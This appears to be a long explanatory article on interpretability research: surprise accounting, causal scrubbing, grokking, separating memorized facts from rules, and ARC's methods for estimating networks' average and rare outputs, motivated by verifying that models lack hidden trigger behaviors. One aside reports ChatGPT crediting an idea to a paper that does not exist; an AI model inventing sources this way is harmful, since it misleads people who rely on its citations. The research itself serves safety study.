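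Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a statistical principle for choosing the model that gives the shortest total description of a dataset, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. The difference is that surprise accounting takes a particular circuit as given and scores explanations of its behavior. Suppose the data are the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE. Minimum description length would select a trivial circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit describes the data very well, but it doesn't explain why ARC's much more complicated circuit also outputs TRUE on every input.

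Nobody can check every input to a real network. A researcher would have to estimate the loss from samples, look for the explanation of that loss with the lowest total surprise, and use that explanation to predict what the network does on inputs too rare to appear in the samples.

It's also hard to count the bits for a trained network. Wu didn't count them for the model that finds the largest of ten numbers, but strongly suspected that the explanation would exceed the budget, which was roughly the number of parameters in the model. So an explanation can produce an excellent estimate and still fail this test because it contains too many details that just happen to work out.

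### When a table of facts is good enough

We can apply the same accounting to athletes' sports. The numbers in this example are invented, not measured from Pythia or any other model. Suppose a network gives the right sport for all 1,500 athletes on a list, and the three possible sports are equally common.

With no explanation, each right answer has a probability of 1/3 and a surprise of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The total for 1,500 athletes is about 2,377 bits. A table of the athletes' sports removes all of this surprise, but each entry is a free choice among three sports, so the table itself takes about 2,377 bits to specify, and the sum of explanation length and remaining surprise stays the same.

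Suppose a rule guesses the sport from the name. For each athlete, it gives one sport a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, and the sport it favors is correct for 60% of the athletes. The surprise is log₂(1/0.6), or 0.737 bits, for each of those 900 athletes and log₂(1/0.2), or 2.322 bits, for each of the other 600, which adds up to about 2,056 bits.

The favored sport is sometimes wrong, which raises the number of bits left. A rule that gave the right sport a probability of 0.6 for every athlete would leave only about 1,105 bits, but it would need to have the answers built in.

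The rule saves 321 bits, so it improves the explanation only if stating it takes fewer bits than that. A broad tendency, such as a link between names from one country and baseball, might take a few dozen bits. If the rule is instead a list that assigns a favored sport to each of many surnames, every entry takes at least 1.585 bits. The list can then include only about 200 surnames, even if specifying which surnames are on it takes no bits, and each surname would have to cover more than seven athletes on average. A longer list would be another table, less accurate than the original.

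Even if stating the rule took no bits, 86% of the original surprise would remain. In ARC's circuit, by contrast, noticing the right patterns eliminated 91% of the surprise.

ARC asks whether a lookup table is a valid explanation of a network that memorizes facts. It answers that an explanation based on how the network generalizes may have lower total surprise, but that the table is good enough if no such explanation exists.

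This score deals with the problem that a table exists even for addition. A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 would take tens of thousands of bits, and the method Llama uses should take far fewer to describe, so the table is a poor explanation. A neuron-by-neuron description of Pythia's lookup would also score worse than the table of sports, because it would take vastly more bits and remove no more surprise.

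ARC's comparison with optimization supports the same conclusion. If the sports are unpredictable, training had to put at least 2,377 bits about them into the weights. The table also contains 2,377 bits, so there is no reason to expect an explanation with fewer.

I think the weak point is that a table can get a good score without mentioning the weights at all.

Two networks that give the same answers in different ways would have the same table of answers. If explanations are judged by the total number of bits, the Google DeepMind team's list of athletes would have been enough, because explaining the five MLP layers would lower the total only if the team found something predictable in the answers.

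Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the explanation. ARC wants explanations that help verify that a network won't behave dangerously in situations nobody has tested. A table of 1,500 sports doesn't help with this, because the same layers might also respond to a rare trigger phrase, for example, and the table wouldn't show it. The table adequately explains the answers it lists, but not the layers that produce them.

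### Testing a circuit by swapping activations

Surprise accounting measures an explanation's value if it is correct, but researchers also need to check that a proposed circuit matches the network. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a systematic test for this, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research developed by drawing on ARC's ideas about heuristic explanations.

The test starts from a hypothesis about which parts of a network compute what. Suppose the inputs are lists of three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one activation represents only whether the first number is greater than 3. That activation should then be interchangeable between the lists 5, 6, 7 and 8, 0, 4, so the researchers run the network on one list but insert the activation from the other. If the hypothesis treats some part as unimportant, they replace its activation with one from a random input. They make all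 the replacements that the hypothesis allows, at every level of the network at once, and measure the loss. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay about the same.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Its full hypothesis recovered 72% of the model's performance, where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the right answers. The team also tested a common account of induction, in which a model that has seen B follow A expects B after the next A. The simple version recovered only 35%, and the team had to add several paths through the network to reach 86%.

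One of the researchers later admitted to not really knowing what such percentages mean. This researcher considers the negative results the work's main contribution. Those results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research a few months later.

The test takes its dataset as given and draws every replacement from it. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that each part of the hypothesized circuit still receives inputs with the same distribution as in the original data. If half the athletes in a dataset play baseball, half still do during the test, so the result can't explain that proportion. The test also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

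For facts, the dataset must also supply the facts themselves. To test whether Pythia's residual stream represents an athlete's sport after layer 6, one would replace Michael Jordan's activations with those of another basketball player. Choosing that player requires a table of athletes and their sports. If the model still answers "basketball", that is evidence that later layers need only the sport, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers retrieve it.

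A hypothesis about the lookup itself is harder to test. If an activation represents the fact that the athlete is Michael Jordan, only an activation from another input about Jordan can replace it. When each athlete appears once in the dataset, the only permitted replacement is the original activation, so nothing changes and this part of the hypothesis passes automatically. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't test a prediction about an input's property if no other input in the dataset shares it. Redwood also notes in the appendix that someone can always write a hypothesis as a lookup table. The method permits this because it is meant to check whether a hypothesis is faithful to the network, not whether it is enlightening.

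Right answers in a hypothesis can make a model look more capable than it is. In an example from the appendix, a model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, which it can't compute. It guesses on easy questions, where a wrong answer loses few points, but answers "I don't know" and scores zero on hard questions, where a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20.

Suppose someone falsely proposes that the model answers hard questions correctly. The test then replaces each hard question with a random question that, under this hypothesis, should produce the same output. Half of the replacements are easy questions on which the model's guess happens to match the correct answer to the hard one. The average score on hard questions rises from 0 to 5 points because the hypothesis supplies the correct answers, even though the model has learned none of them.

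## Networks that learn a rule and its exceptions together

A small model that finds the largest of four numbers needs only a rule, while a network that recalls which sports athletes play needs mostly a list of memorized facts. Language models have to learn both at the same time, often in the same layers. Researchers have studied how networks divide their weights between the two by training small networks on arithmetic, sometimes with wrong answers mixed in, and by removing parts of larger networks.

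### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too, and they worked out how from its weights:

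1. The embedding turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a position on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, the number of times that counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the positions of a and b, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
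3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). This step is linear, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c.
4. The network adds up the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and picks the answer with the highest total.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, but at a single frequency some wrong answers come close. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 45 has a cosine of 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer, 37, gets a total of 5 and 45 gets only about 1.4.

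Several tests support this account. The map from the MLP neurons to the output consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything in the output except those frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

However, networks can implement the same rule with different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer MLPs use many more frequencies for modular addition than one-layer transformers do, and that different training settings can lead to different circuits.

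### How the memorized answers disappear

The network did not start with this algorithm. It soon got every training pair right but failed on new pairs, which it began to answer correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs). Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this kind of delayed generalization in *Grokking* and named it grokking.

Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues measure how much the network relied on it at each stage. They removed the five frequencies from the output and measured the loss on the training pairs. If the network had only memorized these pairs, the loss should barely change, because memorized answers should not depend on five particular frequencies. They also kept only the five frequencies and measured how well the network performed with those alone.

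Until epoch 1,400, the network memorized answers and did not use the five frequencies. It then relied on them more and more until epoch 9,400, although the ordinary loss hardly changed on training or new pairs. The memorized answers disappeared between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only then.

The researchers attribute the cleanup to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Once the algorithm gives the right answers, a table of the same answers no longer lowers the loss, so nothing offsets the shrinking of the weights that store it. Without weight decay or similar regularization, their networks never generalized.

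This cleanup is possible because every entry in the table is redundant. An entry that contradicts the rule would still lower the loss on its own training example, so weight decay could not remove it without raising that loss.

### Training on wrong answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, deliberately added exceptions to a rule. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on half of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random numbers. The network could only memorize these roughly 1,650 answers. When trained without weight decay, it reproduced nearly all of them and also got nearly all of the unseen pairs right.

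To separate the neurons, Doshi and colleagues used the fact that the rule's neurons are periodic. For each neuron, they split its weights over the 97 numbers into frequencies, with amplitudes u₁, u₂ and so on, and calculated

Σ|uₖ|⁴ / (Σ|uₖ|²)².

This ratio is 1 if only one amplitude is nonzero and 1/97 if all 97 are equal. Most neurons fell into either a high group or a low group.

The researchers then removed neurons one at a time and found that the periodic neurons implemented the rule while the others stored the exceptions. When they removed the least periodic neurons first, the network gradually lost the wrong answers it had memorized but stayed accurate on unseen pairs and on the uncorrupted training pairs. When they removed the most periodic neurons first, accuracy on unseen pairs fell, but the network still gave the memorized wrong answers.

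This is close to an algorithm plus a table, but the two parts interact. The periodic neurons compute the true sum for every pair, including the corrupted ones, so the other neurons must outweigh them on about 1,650 pairs without changing the answers to the rest. As with the athletes' sports, predicting the wrong answers would still require the list of them, which is about 11,000 bits of random numbers here.

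With enough weight decay, the network first learned both the rule and the wrong answers, then suddenly stopped giving the wrong answers. It ended with about 65% accuracy on its training data and 100% on unseen pairs, and it gave the true sum even for pairs it had been trained on with a false one. Nearly all its neurons had become periodic. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. Batch normalization, which rescales neurons' activations, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their output.

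Doshi and colleagues counted this as a success because they treated the corrupted answers as errors. If those answers had been facts such as birthdays, the network would have forgotten a third of what it was supposed to learn.

### Facts that look like noise

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a task in which the network should keep the exceptions. (The idea came from a conversation with ChatGPT, which credited it to a paper that doesn't exist.) Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1:

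- with probability 1 − ε, y = sign(w\*·x / √d), where w\* is a hidden list of weights that defines the rule;
- with probability ε, y is +1 or −1 at random, which makes it a fact.

The generalization error is the probability that a network breaks the rule on a new input, and the memorization error is the share of facts in the training data that it gets wrong. A network that learned the rule perfectly but memorized no facts would have a generalization error of zero and a memorization error of 50%, because half of the facts' random labels agree with the rule by chance.

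One can write the same training data without mentioning facts:

y = η · sign(w\*·x / √d), where η is −1 with probability ε/2 and +1 otherwise.

This is the standard model of a rule with noisy labels, except that the evaluator has a record of which examples were facts and tests the network on them. If a fifth of the examples are facts, then a tenth of the labels contradict the rule, and nothing in the data shows whether those labels are facts worth keeping or mistakes.

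Whether an explanation of low loss needs to include memorized exceptions depends on whether the loss is measured on training data or new data. The rule alone explains why Doshi and colleagues' first network does well on unseen pairs, where the exceptions are irrelevant or slightly harmful. Explaining its low training loss requires all the exceptions as well. Questions about birthdays and capitals keep coming up after a language model is trained, so memorized facts matter for its loss on both training data and new data.

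### Capacity, regularization and the choice of kernel

Farné and colleagues calculate both errors exactly for some simple learners as the number of inputs and their dimension grow together. The simplest, a linear classifier, has one weight per dimension. It can't keep both errors low, because weights that match the rule carry no information about random labels. Adjusting the regularization, a penalty of strength λ on large weights, lowers one error but raises the other.

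To add capacity, Farné and colleagues give the learner p fixed random features of the input and train a weight for each. As p grows relative to d, the learner can lower both errors, and with enough features it can recall every fact. In the limit of infinitely many features, the learner becomes a kernel method, which predicts with a weighted sum over the training examples. The kernel K sets how much each example counts, according to the example's similarity ρ to the new input.

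For this task, only two numbers matter about the kernel, so one can use the simple form

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ².

The first term combines weak evidence from many examples and can learn the rule. The second works much like a table with an entry for each example, because squaring shrinks the small similarities between different random inputs almost to zero, as it does in Garcia and colleagues' MLPs. With any μ⋆ above zero and almost no regularization, the learner recalls every fact.

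The balance between the two terms determines what this recall costs. When training minimizes squared error, the regularization that gives the best generalization is

λ = μ₁²(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²,

or practically zero if this is negative. If μ⋆ is too small, the learner needs regularization to learn the rule well, and it then gets some of the facts wrong. If μ⋆ is too large, it recalls every fact but learns the rule less well than it could. When the formula gives exactly zero, the same learner has perfect recall and the lowest generalization error that any of these kernels can reach with squared error.

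In one case, a tenth of the examples were facts and there were about 2.2 examples per dimension. A kernel learner trained with squared error remembered every fact, and its best generalization error was 20.84%, close to the 20.08% minimum for any method. The relative gap grows with more data. With a fixed share of facts, four times as much data only halves the kernel learner's error, while the best possible error falls to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match that faster rate and still remember the facts.

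The researchers also tried the task on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. Cats had the label +1, dogs had −1, and each automobile got a random label that the network had to memorize. Kernel methods again showed a trade-off between the two errors. The researchers then trained convolutional networks, a common design for images, froze everything except the final linear layer, and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularization. For a four-layer network, the setting with the lowest error on new cats and dogs also reproduced the random labels of all 1,228 automobiles.

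The photographs make the task easier in one respect, because every fact is a picture of a car, whereas in the version with random inputs, it is impossible to tell from the input whether an example is a fact. A network that can recognize cars can memorize them separately without distorting its rule for cats and dogs. Language may be closer to the photographs, since a question about someone's birthday is recognizably a request for a fact. The result is therefore encouraging for language models, but it doesn't show that depth solves the harder problem of exceptions that look just like regular cases.

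### Sorting weights by curvature

For language models, nobody knows in advance what the neurons behind a general rule should look like, so researchers can't check for a known pattern such as periodic weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general signal, the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends upward when the weights change slightly in a given direction.

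Changing the weights along a direction that stores one memorized passage can greatly raise the loss on that passage while leaving other text unaffected. If the loss curvature along a direction is 1,000 on one passage in a million and zero on the rest, its average is 0.001, a thousandth of the average for a direction with a curvature of 1 on every passage. Memorization should therefore be concentrated in directions with low average curvature.

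Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They ran about 20 million tokens through it and recorded the activations going into each MLP weight matrix and the gradients coming back, which show how the loss responds to the matrix's output. They used the main patterns in each to split the matrix into a sum of pieces, each pairing one output pattern with one input pattern. K-FAC, a standard approximation, estimates a piece's curvature by multiplying the strengths of its gradient and activation patterns. The researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

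| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training passages exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting memorized historical quotations exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Answering factual questions from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Answering factual questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Answering TriviaQA with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Solving math word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
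| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

On the highlighted tests, the edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74% to 86% on recalling facts from memory and 66% to 74% on mathematics. Its loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.26 bits per token, so the deleted pieces had also helped somewhat in predicting that text.

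The same method worked on an image model that had memorized random labels for 10% of its training pictures. After the edit, the model gave the memorized label for 3.5% of those pictures, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. As in Doshi and colleagues' experiment, removing the exceptions let the rule determine the answer.

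The division is much less clear in the language model. At one layer, memorized passages activated the lower half of the directions only 23% more strongly than other text did. Whether the edited model retained a fact also depended on how common the fact was. Accuracy on questions about who runs a company fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on questions about each country's largest city barely changed. The edited model could still name the capital of France and continue the opening of the US Constitution.

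That text is as arbitrary as any other string, so low curvature can't simply mean "memorized". The ranking seems to measure how widely the model uses a direction. Obscure facts are at the bottom because few texts need them, and a very common fact can survive because many do. An explanation that kept only the high-curvature directions would therefore include some memorized facts and might leave out a rule the model seldom uses.

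### Disabling recall and reasoning

Another approach is to look for whole components that specialize in recall or reasoning. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions of fact and on puzzles that require working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language. They disabled the layers, attention heads and neurons that seemed to specialize in one or the other. Disabling the recall components lowered accuracy on recall by 15% and on reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered accuracy on reasoning by 14% and on recall by 3%.

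This is weak evidence for separate circuits. Most recall ability remained, and with only 30 questions of each type, a drop of 15 percentage points is about four or five questions. Some of the "reasoning" questions were easy to answer from memory, such as which continent Paris is in if it is the capital of France and France is in Europe. The paper describes early layers as specializing in recall and later ones in reasoning, but its most consistent reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18, and its recall layers ranged from 3 to 25. It mentions three families of models but describes in detail only experiments on Qwen.

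### Where arithmetic belongs

Arithmetic answers can be derived from rules, yet Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged arithmetic more than it damaged most recall of facts. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model produced the same steps as before, up to 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Scores on mathematics questions fell by a third, while scores on computer science questions from the same benchmark hardly changed.

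Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized many sums, or may calculate them with precise machinery that it rarely uses for other text. The second explanation would fit Feucht and colleagues' finding that 28 neurons in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B carry out addition. A mechanism that small could have low average curvature even though it follows a general rule. But nobody has shown that OLMo, a different model, adds in the same way.

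Merullo and colleagues tested an older method that learns from examples which weights to switch off. It cut exact recitation of training passages to 6%, but the model's score on the math word problems fell only to 61.0%. This also suggests that arithmetic and recitation don't depend on entirely the same weights. The evidence isn't decisive, because the method left 60% of the historical quotations intact and often made the model produce nonsense when it reached a memorized passage. It may have blocked recitation without removing what the model had stored.

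One could test the two explanations by checking which sums the edit breaks. If the model had memorized its sums, those that appear often in the training text should survive better than rare ones of similar difficulty, as common facts did. If the edit instead damaged a shared mechanism, the errors should depend on the digits. The model might also combine a rule with a memorized table, as children do when they add in school.

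A network can store answers in its weights even when the data follow a rule and the answers are not arbitrary. At epoch 1,400, Nanda and colleagues' network got the training pairs right from memory, although addition modulo 113 could have produced every one of those answers. Explaining its low training loss by saying that it added modulo 113 would have been much shorter than giving a table of about 3,800 sums, but wrong about the mechanism. Anyone who relied on that explanation would have expected correct answers on the other 70% of pairs, where the network was still failing.

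## Predicting a network's behavior from a model of its activations

A good explanation should let us predict how a network behaves on average without running it. ARC has made such predictions its main technical goal. The usual method is to run the network many times. So far, ARC's researchers can beat this method only on networks with random weights, which have never learned a fact.

### From an input distribution to an average output

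The usual method, Monte Carlo sampling, runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. The alternative uses an activation model, a probability distribution that stands in for the network's activations over its inputs. For an MLP, the procedure is:

1. Start with the input distribution, the source of the network's inputs. Suppose the inputs are independent and Gaussian, meaning that each follows a bell curve.
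2. Multiply by the first weight matrix, W. If the inputs have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the results have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply the neurons' nonlinear function. The activations no longer follow a bell curve, so calculate their means and covariances and treat the next layer's weighted sums as Gaussian anyway.
4. Repeat for every layer. The means at the last layer are the estimate.

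Many networks use ReLU as the nonlinear function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input Z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output is

E[max(Z, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point.

If a neuron computes max(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, 0) from two independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the weighted sum has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the average output is φ(0), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 340,000 random inputs to get the typical error down to 0.001.

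Errors first appear at the next layer. Suppose two such neurons have independent inputs, and a third neuron applies ReLU to the first neuron's output minus the second's. Each output has a variance of 0.341, so the difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. Treating the difference as Gaussian gives an average output of 0.329, but the true value is 0.282. The Gaussian fits poorly because both neurons are off a quarter of the time, which makes the difference exactly zero. By the central limit theorem, a sum over hundreds of neurons is usually much closer to Gaussian, so the method should work better in wide networks.

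*Exact closed-form Gaussian moments of residual layers* (2026) derives exact formulas for several activation functions besides ReLU, including GELU, which is common in language models.

### Cumulant propagation

The first-order cumulants of a distribution are its means, and the second-order cumulants are its variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three activations' deviations from their means. Cumulants of third order and higher are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, carries estimates of the cumulants up to a maximum order K through the network. The procedure above is roughly the case K = 2.

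The nonlinear step requires an approximation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) replaces the nonlinear function with the first few terms of a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs. With one term, the estimated covariance between two ReLU neurons' outputs is the covariance between their inputs multiplied by each neuron's probability of being active. If the inputs have variance 1 and covariance 0.2, and each neuron is active half the time, this gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, compared with the exact value of 0.053.

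The same shortcut would give a neuron's own output a variance of 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, when the correct value is 0.341. In a random network with n neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so the terms the shortcut neglects shrink as the network gets wider. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink, so Wu and colleagues calculate variances, and similar quantities at higher orders, separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

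### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center judges its estimates against sampling. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for every network architecture, some mechanistic estimator can predict a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time, given an explanation of the network's structure that is at most roughly as long as its list of weights. Sampling with N random inputs gives an average squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N, so the estimator has to match that error in the time N runs would take.

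ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that an estimator must never rely on unexamined cases resembling examined ones. Suppose a function takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then checks 100 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the function's known structure connects those 100 combinations to the rest. If the function does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should give 1 once it has that explanation.

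Under this principle, an explanation can leave out arbitrary details of a computation. ARC describes a circuit with 100 inputs, only the first ten of which affect its output. By chance, the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation identifies the inputs that matter, but there is no reason for the 49%, so the estimator has to work through the 1,024 cases itself. If it has time for only 512, it counts the rest as half ones and half zeros, and its error is only somewhat smaller than sampling's. Because of cases like this, ARC conjectures only that the estimator can, in general, match sampling.

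Someone could also cheat by writing the average output into the explanation. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and requiring estimates of the average output to be good across contexts. This works because a short explanation can't list the answer for every context.

Wu and colleagues point out that a broad version of the principle would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

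### Wide networks with random weights

In May 2026 Wu and colleagues proved that, for one class of networks, a mechanistic estimator can outperform sampling. The networks are MLPs with n inputs, n outputs and a fixed number of hidden layers, each with n neurons. The weights are independent random numbers with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator takes the weights of one network and predicts that network's average output, not the average over all such networks.

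Sampling needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total, to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The best version of cumulant propagation needs about n/ε², which is n times fewer, because it stores the highest-order cumulants in a factored form that takes less work to update. The proof assumes that the nonlinear functions are polynomials and that ε² is at most about 1/n². It also leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't show how wide a network must be before cumulant propagation takes fewer operations than sampling.

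The researchers tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. They got the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs. For the same number of operations, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. Spreading the sampled inputs evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

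These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

Depth is a more basic problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to find better methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the methods contestants tried on 32-layer networks, rules out propagating moments or cumulants as a competitive approach at that depth.

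### Estimating rare events

The advantage over sampling is largest for events that almost never appear in samples. ARC is especially interested in these events because a harmful behavior might be too rare to appear in any test but still occur once millions of people use a model.

If a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, it has about a 3 in 10 million chance of exceeding 3, which is five standard deviations above the mean. A formula gives this probability immediately, while a million random inputs would probably not contain a single case. But the formula depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's tail, and a small departure from a bell curve can change the answer by a large factor.

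Wu and colleagues tested how well cumulant propagation estimates small probabilities. They replaced the last ReLU in their networks with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They compared cumulant propagation up to the third order with 5,695 sampled runs, which used a similar amount of computation. Once the true probability fell below about 1 in 5,700, sampling did worse than always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, and it beat every other method until they were nearly 10,000 times smaller. Fitting a bell curve to sampled activations worked less well, mostly because it ignored the third- and higher-order cumulants.

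Knowing more about the structure can bring larger gains. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas waiting for all three conditions to occur together would take about 10¹⁸. But the estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

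The estimates can also replace sampled losses in training, because one can calculate how they change with the weights. Wu and colleagues trained a network with 8 neurons per layer this way to imitate a random one with 16. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. This may be because errors in sampled losses partly cancel out over many steps, while the errors of a mechanistic estimate can add up.

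### Why a network with facts is harder

A random network has no memorized facts to explain. A network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons has 327,680 weights, which are as arbitrary as a list of birthdays, but the estimator receives all of them. The weights don't refer to anything outside the network, the estimator doesn't have to judge whether the network's outputs are correct, and the input distribution takes one line to specify.

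Random weights also justify ignoring high-order cumulants, because when a neuron sums hundreds of activations with random weights, their departures from a Gaussian mostly cancel. Training can arrange the weights so that particular departures add up instead.

For example, suppose a network reads names that combine Michael or Tim with Jordan or Duncan, all four equally often, and has learned to answer "yes, a basketball player" only for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Each first name and each surname gets a yes half the time, so the answer is uncorrelated with either one. An activation model that contains only means and covariances would therefore treat the answer as independent of the name and estimate a loss of 1 bit per question. The network's real loss is close to zero because the first name and surname together determine the answer, a dependence that appears only in a third-order cumulant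 linking first name, surname and answer.

Tracking all third-order cumulants would solve this example, but not the general problem. A layer with 256 neurons has about 2.8 million sets of three different neurons, and a fact might depend on four or five parts of a prompt. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for an MLP with one hidden layer once training has set the output weights, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. It hopes to give the estimator advice about which cumulants to track, and to update that advice as training proceeds. For memorized facts, the advice wouldn't have to include the answers, since the weights contain them, but it would have to identify a great many special cases.

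ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. It expects the inductive step, which must account for training, to be much harder. In announcing the contest, ARC acknowledges that good estimates for trained networks are hard to make "even for tiny models".

### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC studied trained networks before it turned to random ones. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. They asked how often random input would lead a model to choose a particular token as its top prediction. (Wilson Wu, who worked on the random MLPs, is a different researcher.)

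The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or random pieces of Python code, with each token chosen independently of the others. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs and selected 256 tokens that the model predicted on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method estimated these probabilities using only 65,536 runs, too few for even the most common of these tokens to appear once on average.

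Two of the methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal values on sampled inputs. The simpler one fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the project, Hilton (2025) explains that the team had first tried to model the scores as Gaussian, but the body of the distribution predicted its tails poorly.

The other method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activations just before the unembedding into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and treats them as independent. Suppose three samples have a-values of 1, 2 and 5 and b-values of 4, 0 and 1, and the target token has the highest logit if a + b is at least 8. The samples' own sums are 5, 2 and 6, so none reaches 8. But combining every a with every b gives nine sums, and one of them, 5 + 4, does reach 8, so the estimated probability is 1/9. With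 65,536 samples, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting the values avoids having to check each one.

The competing methods used importance sampling, which looks for inputs that produce the target token. It draws inputs from a new distribution that favors promising tokens, then corrects for the change. For example, if an input is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. One version raised the probability of each input token separately. The other changed one token at a time, which let it find tokens that produce the target only in combination.

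Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

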